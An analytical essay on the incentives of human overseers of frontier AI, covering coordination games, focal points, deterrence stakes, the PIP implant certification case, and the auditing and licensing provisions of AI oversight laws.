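Suppose an accountant, a former AI researcher and a lawyer in an attorney general's office all learn that an auditor left a failed safety test out of a report. The accountant thinks the omission is serious, the researcher thinks the test was poor, and the lawyer doubts that anyone could prove a breach. None of them wants to complain alone. If a public rule required auditors to report every failed test, each could expect the other two to call the omission a breach.

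The game between two overseers in the previous section assumed that an overseer who follows the rules always recognises and reports a colleague who shades. Suppose they do so only with probability q. Following the rules is then the better choice when

p ≥ 8/(4 + qF).

With a penalty F of 20 and a rule clear enough that q is 1, an overseer needs to be 33% confident that the other will follow, as before. If half of all soft reports look arguable, q is 0.5 and the required confidence rises to 57%, the same as if the penalty were halved.

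A vague rule also exposes honest overseers to complaints. If a candid report is penalized with probability e, then q − e replaces q in the formula. When colleagues punish 60% of soft reports and 40% of candid ones, an overseer is better off following the rules only if they are certain the other overseer will comply, even with a penalty of 20.

### Focal points

*Law, Coercion, and Expression* (Rasmusen, 2015) describes two suspects who must each give the police an alibi without talking to each other. If the alibis match, both go free, and if they differ, each gets five years. Either alibi would work, but each suspect has to guess which one the other will pick. A focal point is an option that stands out, so that people expect one another to choose it.

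The legal scholar Richard McAdams argued in *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) that law can provide a focal point. His example in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* is a one-way street sign, which could work even if drivers faced no penalty and had no respect for the authority that put it up. Drivers obey the sign because they expect oncoming traffic to obey it.

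In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) tested in a laboratory whether highlighting one outcome helps people coordinate on it. Their game resembled two drivers meeting at a junction, where each wants the other to give way but the worst result comes when neither does. Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when the players could see that a mechanical device had picked the message at random. A message from another participant worked significantly better than a random one only if that participant had earned the role on merit. An agency that writes standards for AI auditors could therefore get some coordination just by choosing a standard, and perhaps more if auditors think the agency is competent to choose.

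The same sign can fail where people have different expectations. In a review of McAdams's book, Gulati reports that most drivers in one Indian town treat a stop sign as a suggestion, and that coming to a full stop would probably cause an accident. Posner complains in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law* that earlier game-theoretic work on social norms seemed able to explain too much. McAdams and Nadler concede in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* that the effect is extremely hard to test outside the laboratory.

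### Officials who share a test for law, and citizens who share a limit

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a similar idea to officials in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He separated primary rules, which govern conduct, from secondary rules, which people use to identify, change and apply the primary ones. The most basic secondary rule is the rule of recognition, the test by which officials decide what counts as law. In Illinois, part of that test is whether the legislature passed a bill and the governor signed it. The test exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise colleagues who don't, not because a higher law makes it valid.

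According to *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011), the philosopher Gerald Postema later argued that this practice solves a coordination problem among officials. Judges who applied their own test of legal validity would achieve little, because other judges would reverse their decisions and the police would ignore them. Officials in Illinois agree that the state's frontier AI law counts as law, but auditors have no comparable agreement about the auditing standards it tells them to follow.

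Ordinary people can hold officials to a limit in the same way. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler needs the support of only one group, so a protest by either group alone fails, while a joint protest removes the ruler from power. The ruler can therefore rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. To prevent this, the groups must agree in advance on which acts both will resist, even when only one of them is the victim. They rarely do this on their own, because they have different interests and different ideas of what a ruler may do. A constitution can help by listing the acts to resist. Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which the Declaration of Rights named royal acts that Parliament would no longer tolerate.

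A frontier developer choosing an auditor is in a position similar to the ruler's, because it needs only one willing firm. Auditors who wanted to resist the dismissal of a blunt colleague would have to agree on which dismissals count as retaliation.

The rule also has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Dragu and Polborn suggest that publicity campaigns for human rights law could restrain governments for this reason. When a ban on torture is well known, a soldier who is ordered to break it has a reason to expect other soldiers to refuse.

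### What a rule needs before people will punish for it

Hadfield and Weingast built a model to find what features a rule needs for people to enforce it without police or courts. In the model, two buyers pay one seller in advance for goods each period, and the seller sometimes has a chance to cheat. The buyers have different, private views of what counts as cheating, and each can punish the seller only by not buying for a period.

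In an invented example, the price is 100, a proper delivery costs the seller 55, and the seller values next period's profit at 90% of this period's. Cheating saves the seller 55. Losing one buyer for a period costs the seller 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, so a boycott by one buyer doesn't deter cheating. A boycott by both buyers does, because it costs the seller 81.

A boycott also hurts the buyer, who goes without the goods. Suppose the goods are worth 150 to each buyer and the seller gets a chance to cheat one time in five. By the model's formulas, a buyer who sees the other already boycotting under a public rule should join if at least 7% of the deliveries this buyer privately considers wrongful are also wrongful under the rule. The buyer who starts the boycott goes without the goods for longer and may end up boycotting alone. If the other buyer has a one-half chance of joining, the first buyer should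 start only if that share is at least 31%. People who disagree about a great deal can therefore enforce the same rule, but the one who goes first needs a rule that covers more of what they consider wrongful. An evaluator deciding whether to be the first to report a rival is in the same position as the buyer who starts the boycott.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) lists the features that a rule, and the institution that interprets it, must have for this to work. Hadfield and Weingast derive their list from what a buyer has to know before joining a boycott, whereas legal philosophers had derived similar lists from ideas of fairness.

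| Feature | Why a person deciding whether to punish needs it |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Everyone can look up what counts as a breach |
| Clarity, consistency and a single answer, with one authority to settle doubts | Everyone reaches the same verdict on the same act |
| Stability | The punisher pays now for protection that comes later |
| Prospectivity, and decisions that match the published rules | The wrongdoer can know the rule before acting, and the punisher can predict later rulings |
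| Generality | People can apply the rule to cases nobody foresaw |
| Impersonal, neutral and independent reasoning | The verdict does not depend on who gives it |
| Public reasoning and an open process | People with unusual cases can argue them, and others learn from the result |

They argue that such a system can tolerate very little ambiguity. When everybody reads the rule alike, a buyer who fails to boycott a cheat clearly signals that the rule is no longer worth enforcing. If the case was arguable, that buyer may have read the rule differently, and the other buyer can't tell whether the arrangement has broken down. The claim that little ambiguity is tolerable is conjecture, since they prove only that unambiguous rules are enough and don't establish how much ambiguity would be too much. The model also has no free riders, because both buyers have to act. In a market with ten auditors, each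 might leave the complaint to the other nine.

Frontier AI audits lack several of these features. The Illinois law is public and gives more than a year's notice, but it names no body to decide what a competent audit includes. The White House Accord offers even less to coordinate on. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop some.

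### Schauer's case for coercion

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks such accounts understate the role of force. In *The Force of Law* (2015), as Rasmusen describes it, Schauer criticises Hart's idea of the "puzzled man", who wants to do right and looks to the law to learn what that is. On this account, many people are puzzled about morality, but few consult the statute book except to avoid punishment. Legislatures mostly pass laws to make people do what they would rather not do, and most people won't change their behaviour without a threat. In Nadler's (2017) summary, Schauer claims that law affects people's decisions almost only where it can coerce them.

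For overseers, Schauer is right to start from the need for sanctions. Candour often costs an auditor money, whereas a driver benefits from driving on the same side as everyone else. In the game between two overseers, a penalty below 4 is too small to hold them to the rule, however clear it is. Dragu and Polborn likewise find that sanctions are necessary to restrain a ruler who prefers an unlawful policy. McAdams also accepts that coercion is an important part of how law works.

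But somebody has to impose the penalty, and they usually need others' support. Schauer counts shame, loss of reputation and exclusion from cooperation as coercion, which makes the buyers' boycott coercive too. Much of the disagreement disappears under that definition. A shared rule helps people coerce one another, and without one, they may not agree on whom to punish.

### One law for officials and everyone else

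Rules can also be shared in that officials are subject to the same ones as everyone else. The English jurist A. V. Dicey made this part of his definition of the rule of law in 1885. Under his definition, a prime minister, constable or tax collector who acts without legal authority should answer for it in the ordinary courts, like any other citizen. An AI regulator who leaked a developer's secrets for money would therefore face the same theft and bribery laws as anyone else. The FRONTIER Act departs from this principle by giving IVOs, the licensed private assessors, immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

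The political theorist Paul Gowder argues in *The logic of commitment* that equal law is also easier to enforce against the powerful. People will take risks to uphold a legal system only if it serves their interests reasonably well. If the law disregards a group whose help is needed to restrain officials, that group has little reason to help. In ancient Athens, the poorest male citizens had equal legal rights, and the city relied on their numbers and arms to make magistrates obey the law. Women, slaves and resident foreigners were not needed for this, and the law did not treat them as equals.

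Gowder's argument thus predicts equality only among people who already have some power. Hadfield and Weingast's model has the same limit, because if two buyers are enough for a boycott, the rule doesn't have to account for a third buyer.

Legal systems also suffer shocks. A king might build a central army and no longer depend on the nobles who used to restrain him. Merchants have no reason to help the nobles if the law protects only nobles, so Gowder expects laws that protect more groups to last longer. He admits that this goes beyond his evidence, and that a very unequal system can survive for centuries if nobody tests it. A larger group is also harder to organise, although shared rules make that easier.

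Rival firms, small research groups, the developer's employees and state officials are among those who could expose a bad auditor in AI oversight. Of the evaluators, the small groups have the least business to lose by complaining. But they would have less reason to defend the rules on auditors if those rules came to favour a few large firms, for instance through licensing conditions that small groups could not afford.

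### Two standards in the FRONTIER Act

An overseer's colleagues can punish a breach only if they can recognise it, so a useful test of any standard is whether an outsider could tell that an auditor broke it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two standards that differ greatly on this test.

The first applies to the annual compliance audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own published framework and describes any material deviations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before each release, testers will make 500 attempts to get past the model's safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon, but its log shows only 200. If the audit report does not mention the shortfall, anyone with the framework, the log and the report can see the omission. Two honest auditors might still disagree over whether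 200 attempts amount to substantial compliance, but both would have to address the shortfall.

But few outsiders would have all three documents. The public gets a redacted report. The Under Secretary of Commerce gets an unredacted one, but the provision on compliance audits requires the developer to keep only the report, not the records behind it. Germer (2026) makes a related criticism of the bill in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The test also depends on how the developer wrote its framework, since a promise to do "appropriate testing" would be almost impossible to break.

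The second standard applies to the IVOs that continuously assess the largest developers. They must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They are to consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risk.

Two competent auditors consider the same model and the same 200 attempts, all of which failed. They agree that the model will bring benefits worth $4 billion a year and that the relevant catastrophe would kill 200,000 people. Both value each life at $10 million, which puts the loss at $2 trillion. They differ on three other estimates.

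| Estimate | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to misuse the model each year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the model's help then leads to the catastrophe | 2% | 5% |
| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Expected yearly loss | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Verdict against $4 billion in benefits | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

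Neither auditor has made a mistake. B's 0.5% comes from the formula in the previous section, (m + 1)/(n + 2), with no successes in 200 attempts. A's 0.25% comes from another textbook formula, (m + ½)/(n + 1), which starts from a slightly different assumption about what was likely before any testing. Both auditors are guessing how many serious attempts criminals and terrorists will make, and no experiment has measured the last figure. Their estimates of each quantity differ by at most a factor of 2.5, but the products of those estimates differ by a factor of ten.

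Suppose A chose the lower figures to please the client. The bill's ban on misrepresentation applies only if the IVO acted "knowingly". A can defend every number, so an investigator would need something like an incriminating email to prove the motive. Later events are unlikely to settle the matter, because ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.5% likely if A is right and 95% likely if B is. B could also have picked the higher figures to avoid blame, and nobody could show that either.

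The bill partly makes up for this by regulating the IVO's procedure. An applicant for a licence must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. An outsider who has the plan can check whether the IVO followed it, much as they would check compliance with a framework. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, and the IVO must keep its supporting materials for at least five years. But if A's approved plan allows both formulas, A has followed the plan whichever one it used.

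Revocation is also possible if models the IVO verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. The Under Secretary would have to estimate the same probabilities to make that finding, and A could fairly object that the Under Secretary had merely agreed with B.

These licensing rules apply only to IVOs. A compliance auditor needs relevant experience and no financial interest in the developer, but it needs no licence under the bill, so the government has none to revoke. The bill therefore gives the government its strongest power over IVOs, the overseers whose faults are hardest to prove.

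Publishing the estimates would help rivals see which assumptions the verdict depends on. A's report, for example, could state that the verdict changes if the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.2%, which is $4 billion divided by $2 trillion. Rivals could also compare reports over time. An auditor who picked the lower of two defensible figures half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of picking it in 20 cases out of 20. A record of 20 low picks would therefore reveal a lean toward low estimates, but it would not distinguish a captured auditor from a sincere optimist.

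### The cost of clear rules

The clearer standard is not necessarily safer, because a developer can comply fully with a framework that requires too little. Rasmusen describes a similar effect in contract law, where people who would have felt bound by the spirit of a promise can excuse themselves by pointing to the contract's wording. If a developer promises 500 test attempts in its framework and an auditor counts them, the developer may stop after the 500th even if the 499th nearly succeeded. It may also revise the framework to require only 200 attempts.

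The FRONTIER Act limits this in two ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer that materially changed its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. The vaguer standard is a further safeguard, because it lets an IVO find a framework inadequate even if the developer followed it faithfully. If that standard were dropped because it is hard to check, nobody outside the government would be responsible for saying when a framework is inadequate.

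Clear rules also go out of date, particularly if they specify a technique. A requirement for 200 attempts by human testers could become a poor test once attackers use AI agents that make thousands. National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the Accord partly because the companies can adapt their commitments as the technology changes. It adds that a public promise may still have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks it.

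The bill would have the Under Secretary review the framework rules every year and revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. But the Under Secretary could only raise, not lower, the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, one of the bill's clearest rules. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress acted.

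Frequent revision also has a drawback. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the seller only needs to know the current period's rule, but the buyers must believe it will last, because they give something up now in return for later protection. An auditor who turns away a client under this year's standard wants some assurance that next year's will not permit what the client asked for. Annual changes are less damaging if one authority makes them, explains them publicly and applies them only to later audits.

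### Common standards and overlapping laws

Some auditors want common standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the White House Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so Desai has a commercial interest in rules that require them, but the argument about undercutting is sound. Without a standard, a cheap audit that skips half the tests looks efficient. A standard lets competitors point to the missing tests.

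A common standard can also lead auditors to adopt the same bad method. If they all used A's formula because the standard named it, none would be in breach and nobody would produce B's estimate. A standard does less of this harm when it specifies what auditors must disclose, such as failed tests and the estimates behind a verdict, and leaves the judgement to them.

The overlapping state laws help where they use the same words. Their definitions of catastrophic risk nearly match, so officials in one state can readily understand a finding made for another. But the laws differ on auditors' conflicts of interest. California bans job negotiations during an audit, which goes further than Illinois's rule against financial interests, so the same talks may be lawful in Illinois if the report discloses them. A colleague who hears about the talks would first have to work out which law applied, and could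 not assume that others would reach the same answer.

Several enforcers can share one rule, however, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal standard, so a case that the federal attorney general neglected might still reach a court. This would preserve much of the benefit of many enforcers without requiring auditors to follow many rules. But a federal suit over the same violations would suspend a state's case, which could resume only if the court dismissed the federal claims without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could therefore block state cases by suing it and settling cheaply.

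## What does an overseer personally lose by breaking the rules?

In the game between two overseers, the penalty F was an invented number. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Becker and Stigler asked how much a police officer or inspector must stand to lose before honesty becomes the better choice.

### How large the stake must be

Suppose an auditor would earn an extra $200,000 by leaving a failed test out of a report, as a share of the client's next contract. Call this gain b. Let q be the chance that somebody detects the omission and can prove it. The stake, S, is what the auditor would then lose: pay above what the next best job offers, plus any bond or fine. Breaking the rule brings in b for certain and costs S with probability q, for an average of b − qS. Complying brings in nothing extra, so the auditor does at least as well by complying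 when

q × S ≥ b.

If the chance of losing the stake for breaking the rule, q, is 0.2, the stake must reach $1 million to offset a $200,000 gain. With a stake of $600,000, the auditor would expect to lose only $120,000, which is less than the gain.

Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, derives a version in which a detected official also forfeits the gain. The official then keeps b only with probability 1 − q, so the stake must be at least b(1 − q)/q, or $800,000. This version suits a bribe that the police can confiscate, while the first suits an auditor who has already collected the fee. Both versions assume that a one-in-five chance of losing $1 million is no worse than a certain loss of $200,000. Most people would find the risk of ruin worse, so a smaller stake may be enough.

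An overseer who is paid more than they could earn elsewhere has more to lose from dismissal early in their career. An inspector who earns $50,000 a year more than they could elsewhere, and expects to stay for 20 years, would lose about $620,000 if dismissed, with future pay discounted at 5% a year. Two years before retirement, the same inspector would lose about $93,000. Becker and Stigler proposed to offset this decline with a pension that a dishonest official would forfeit.

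Many AI evaluators in government earn less than a frontier developer would pay them, so they have no wage premium to lose if they are dismissed. They may stay because they value the work, which dismissal would take away, but their employer can't rely on salary to keep them honest. Most of the deterrent has to come from something else, such as the risk of losing a reputation that future employers care about.

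A bond is one alternative. In Olken's account, Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job for b(1 − q)/q, which is $800,000 in the example, and paying the official enough to earn it back through honest service. The government could then save money by checking rarely. But if q fell to 0.02, the price would rise to $9.8 million, which few evaluators could pay. Olken adds that a government collecting large entry fees would be tempted to dismiss people without cause. Private employers don't rely on huge penalties and rare checks either. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* attributes this mainly to legal limits on penalty clauses and to the damage that harsh punishment does to morale.

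The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky used a 1996 crackdown on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires to test how detection and pay work together. As Olken reports, they compared the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was heaviest, and were still 9.7% below their original level in the next seven months, after monitoring had eased. Purchasing officers' pay had no detectable effect until the researchers took the monitoring into account. In the later phase, each extra 10% that officers earned over what their next best job would pay went with a further fall in prices of about 2.5%. This fits the formula, since a large stake deters nobody when q is near zero and adds little when q is so high that nearly everyone complies. However, salaries were not set at random, so the better-paid officers may have differed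 in other ways.

Detecting a breach is easier than proving it. In an experiment in Indonesia, Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their road projects, when the usual chance was 4%. To measure theft, a separate team dug samples out of the finished roads, priced the materials with nearby suppliers and compared the cost with the village's accounts. In the villages told to expect an audit, 19.2% of spending on the roads' main items was still missing, compared with 27.7% in the other villages (p = 0.06). The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages they inspected, but mostly procedural lapses such as missing receipts, which would not prove theft.

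Some officials also changed their methods. The auditors checked the books and the construction site but not who worked there, and relatives of project heads became more likely to get paid work on audited projects. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) finds the same pattern across many studies, in which officials respond to incentives but the effect of a reform often fades as they find other strategies.

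The chance of detection, q, also depends on how many colleagues are honest, and in a model Olken gives, it equals the share of honest officials. If a dishonest official gains $200,000 but forfeits it when detected, a stake of $200,000 is enough to deter dishonesty only while at least half of officials are honest. Below that share, officials gain by being dishonest, and dishonesty spreads. A temporary crackdown that raises the honest share above half can therefore have a permanent effect. This is one way out of the bad equilibria described earlier.

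### What auditors, officials and judges stand to lose

The three kinds of overseer have very different stakes.

| Possible loss | Private auditor | Regulator's employee | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and pay | Clients, or a job at the auditing firm | Job and sometimes pension; a developer may pay more | Office, but removal is rare |
| Licence | Registration in California; an IVO's designation or licence | Usually none, except for lawyers and other licensed professionals | Usually the right to practise law |
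| Damages | Claims for negligence, fraud or breach of contract, unless a statute grants immunity | Rarely; the government usually defends the claim, and often has immunity | Almost none for judicial decisions |
| Criminal penalties | Fraud, false statements to the government | Bribery, conflicts of interest | Bribery |
| Reputation | Future business, though some clients prefer leniency | Promotion and the next job | Standing among lawyers and other judges |

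California's new AB 1405 contains no rule making auditors liable for failing to flag a serious problem, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters. The Bakersfield television station KERO had reported otherwise, citing a local professor. The law requires auditors to report their results, suggest remedies for the deficiencies they identify and disclose gaps in their evidence. The agency can remove a violator from its registry, but only after written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Under SB 813, the companion law on IVOs, also published by CalMatters, failing to meet a standard does not in itself create liability either. Someone harmed by an AI system could still sue the auditor for ordinary negligence, but would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

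The enacted law forbids auditors from negotiating a job with the audited company during the audit. Anyone who worked for the company on the matter under audit in the previous 12 months may not audit it. KERO also reported a 12-month ban on auditors taking a job with the company after the audit, but that ban appeared only in earlier drafts. AB 1405 probably does more to raise q than S. An auditing firm may not stop its employees from reporting its violations or punish them for doing so, and those employees are the most likely to know that a manager deleted a finding.

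Regulators' employees seldom pay damages for their mistakes. When someone sues over a federal employee's negligence at work, the United States normally replaces the employee as defendant. The government is immune if the employee was exercising policy discretion, for example in deciding how many companies to inspect. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a family sued after an infant caught polio from a vaccine, alleging that a federal agency had licensed it without receiving the test data its regulations required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific, mandatory rule. Clear rules for officials therefore expose the government to more lawsuits than vague ones, but the official who ignored the rule still pays no damages.

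State law gives similar protection. California's Government Code makes public employees immune from liability for discretionary licensing decisions, so an official who designated an unfit IVO would be unlikely to owe damages. Lawyers in an attorney general's office are also generally immune from liability for deciding not to bring a case. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, and a federal official who sells a decision faces up to 15 years in prison. But an official who goes easy on a developer in the hope of a job there, without any agreement, probably hasn't committed bribery and mainly risks losing their current job.

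### The company that certified PIP's implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. To sell the implants in Europe, PIP needed a certificate from a private organisation known as a notified body. Its notified body was the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, after French authorities exposed the fraud. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Its inspectors had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, without examining the company's business records or testing an implant. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone.

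In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that certification serves to protect patients, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same German court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages for injuries to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

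French courts eventually reached a different result. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and ordered provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 1,700 women. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court revived the case in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021. The French litigation depended partly on a check that required no prior suspicion, a comparison of PIP's purchases of the approved gel with the number of implants it made.

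The German outcome gives certifiers a poor incentive. If a duty to investigate begins only with a warning sign, a certifier that never opens the purchase records is less likely to incur that duty. EU legislators partly corrected this in 2017 by requiring unannounced audits of device manufacturers at least once every five years. A notified body that skips them now breaks a clear rule, which a patient can prove more easily than poor judgement.

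The cases also show how little of a firm's liability may reach the people who do its work. The patients sued companies, and no inspector had to pay them. PIP's founder was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud, but the inspectors faced only the penalties their employer chose to impose, many years after their visits, when some might have left. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. Insurance makes victims more likely to be compensated, but it also reduces the firm's own losses, unless the insurer raises premiums for careless certifiers.

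### Losing a licence under the FRONTIER Act

US legislators propose to protect IVOs from most lawsuits of this kind. Under the House bill, a licensed IVO could be sued over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law on medical emergencies, which requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose. The negligence that the Paris court found would not be enough. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, but could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack would have no claim against the IVO, because the exception for willful misconduct does not cover property.

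The main threat to an IVO is therefore the loss of its licence. The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to revoke it:

- The IVO's plan for its assessments was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work.
- A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- A model it verified fails, or has failed, to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.
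- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the bill, which include the ban on knowing misrepresentation.

The fourth ground requires only a finding that the model fell short of the standard, without any dishonesty, carelessness or catastrophe. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the failing in a report and recommended corrective action that would have been adequate. It must also show that the failing occurred because the developer did not take that action, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

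This exception is justified because revoking the licence of an IVO that gave a clear warning would punish it for the developer's decision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that regulation normally holds people responsible on the assumption that they both know about a risk and can control it. An IVO may know that a safeguard is weak, but only the developer can repair it.

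The rule deters firms that expect to earn a lot from future assessments. If the licence is worth $20 million in future profit, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of revocation costs the firm an expected $200,000. The rule does little to deter a firm that plans to leave the market or an employee who is about to take another job. The bill requires the IVO's lead assessment partner to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material, but it sets no penalty for that person. Prosecutors could perhaps use the general federal law against knowingly false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison.

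The exception may also encourage IVOs to write long lists of warnings. Suppose an IVO notices 40 minor weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, and each one it leaves out of its report carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it the $20 million licence. The expected loss from each omission is $20,000. If writing up a weakness and a remedy costs $3,000, the IVO has a financial reason to include all 40, even if its staff believe only three deserve attention. The developer has 14 days to respond in writing to the recommendations, and could easily spend most of that time on the other 37.

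Listing remedies protects the IVO only if each one is adequate. The IVO must also give a signed opinion, within seven days of the developer's response, on whether the developer's actions are enough. These requirements discourage vague warnings. However, the exception does not apply if the developer carries out every recommendation and the model still falls short, so the IVO is safest when it recommends more than the developer is willing to do. But it also wants to keep the client, so it might write demanding recommendations for minor problems and say little about the one that could stop a release.

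An IVO must submit a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But if the weakness existed all along, the Under Secretary could attribute the failure to the IVO's first assessment and revoke its licence even if it reported the mistake. The exception would encourage more candour if it protected an IVO that had followed its approved plan with reasonable care and promptly reported what it had missed.

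### How accountability produces over-caution

Overseers who pad a report with minor warnings are being over-cautious, protecting themselves from blame in a way that undermines the rule's purpose. Whether a strict or a lenient choice is safer for an overseer depends on who is likely to complain.

The economist Canice Prendergast argued in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) that officials can avoid trouble by giving people what they want. Agencies often learn about officials' mistakes through complaints, and people complain only about mistakes that hurt them. They appeal when they are wrongly refused a benefit but keep quiet when they wrongly receive one. In Prendergast's model, an agency may therefore do better to ignore some justified complaints or to delay decisions. A developer will likewise protest if an evaluator wrongly calls its model dangerous, but it has no reason to report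 one who wrongly calls it safe.

Prendergast later studied the Los Angeles police, who began investigating complaints against officers much more strictly in 1998. Arrests fell by about 40% relative to reported crimes, and recovered after the department relaxed the policy in late 2002. Officers called their response "drive and wave". An officer who stays in the car gives nobody a reason to complain, but residents are worse off if fewer criminals are caught.

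Clare Leaver found a similar pattern among regulators in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009). In Leaver's model, regulators on short contracts want to look competent to future employers. A regulated firm publicises mistakes that hurt it and stays quiet about those that help it, so regulators favour the firm more often to protect their reputations. Leaver tested this on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in US states, whose terms of office vary in length. Commissions with shorter terms reviewed companies' rates of return less often, and households in their states paid higher prices. The states may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that regulators can be lenient without bribes or sympathy for the industry.

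When officials worry about auditors instead, they may overpay for what they buy. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) compared the prices that Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods. They attributed 83% of the waste to inefficiency that didn't benefit the officials, and the rest to causes such as corruption. Central government bodies paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous ones such as universities, even though superiors watched the central bodies more closely. When a national purchasing agency offered ready-made contracts, the officials who had been paying the most were especially likely to use them. Corrupt officials would have had reason to avoid these contracts, which leave less room for kickbacks, but officials afraid of auditors would welcome them because nobody has to justify buying from the approved supplier.

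*Distortion by Audit*, by Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, examines how audits affected public purchasing in Chile. The national audit agency used a scoring rule to choose whom to inspect, so the researchers could compare public bodies just above and just below the cut-off. After an audit, officials held fewer competitive auctions and bought more through direct contracts. An auction involves more steps than a direct contract, so auditors had more to check and more chances to find a fault. The audits therefore discouraged the method legislators regarded as the safeguard against favouritism.

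An AI agency's evaluators will make fewer adverse findings if they must justify each one in a long memo that the developer's lawyers will challenge, while a favourable finding needs only a signature. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have this imbalance, since the Secretary of Commerce must defend an order suspending a model but not a decision to do nothing.

### Judging the decision and its record

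*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging overseers on how they reached major decisions about frontier AI and what they recorded at the time, whatever happened later. Before anyone acted on such a decision, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. If something went badly wrong, a public review would examine whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left critics unpunished. A reasonable decision would be defensible even if it turned out badly, but ignoring a warning without a written reason would not be.

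Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging surgeons by results leads some to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates down. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, surgeons operated on healthier patients and sicker patients did worse. An IVO that could lose its licence whenever a model it verified falls short has a similar reason to turn away the developers whose models most need examination.

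Penalizing overseers for bad results is also a weak deterrent when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a lenient report comes to light only if the model causes a catastrophe, and the chance of that is 0.5%. By Becker and Stigler's condition, deterring an overseer who would gain $200,000 from such a report requires that they stand to lose $40 million, which is more than almost any auditor or official has at stake. A review of records can find the breach before the model does any harm.

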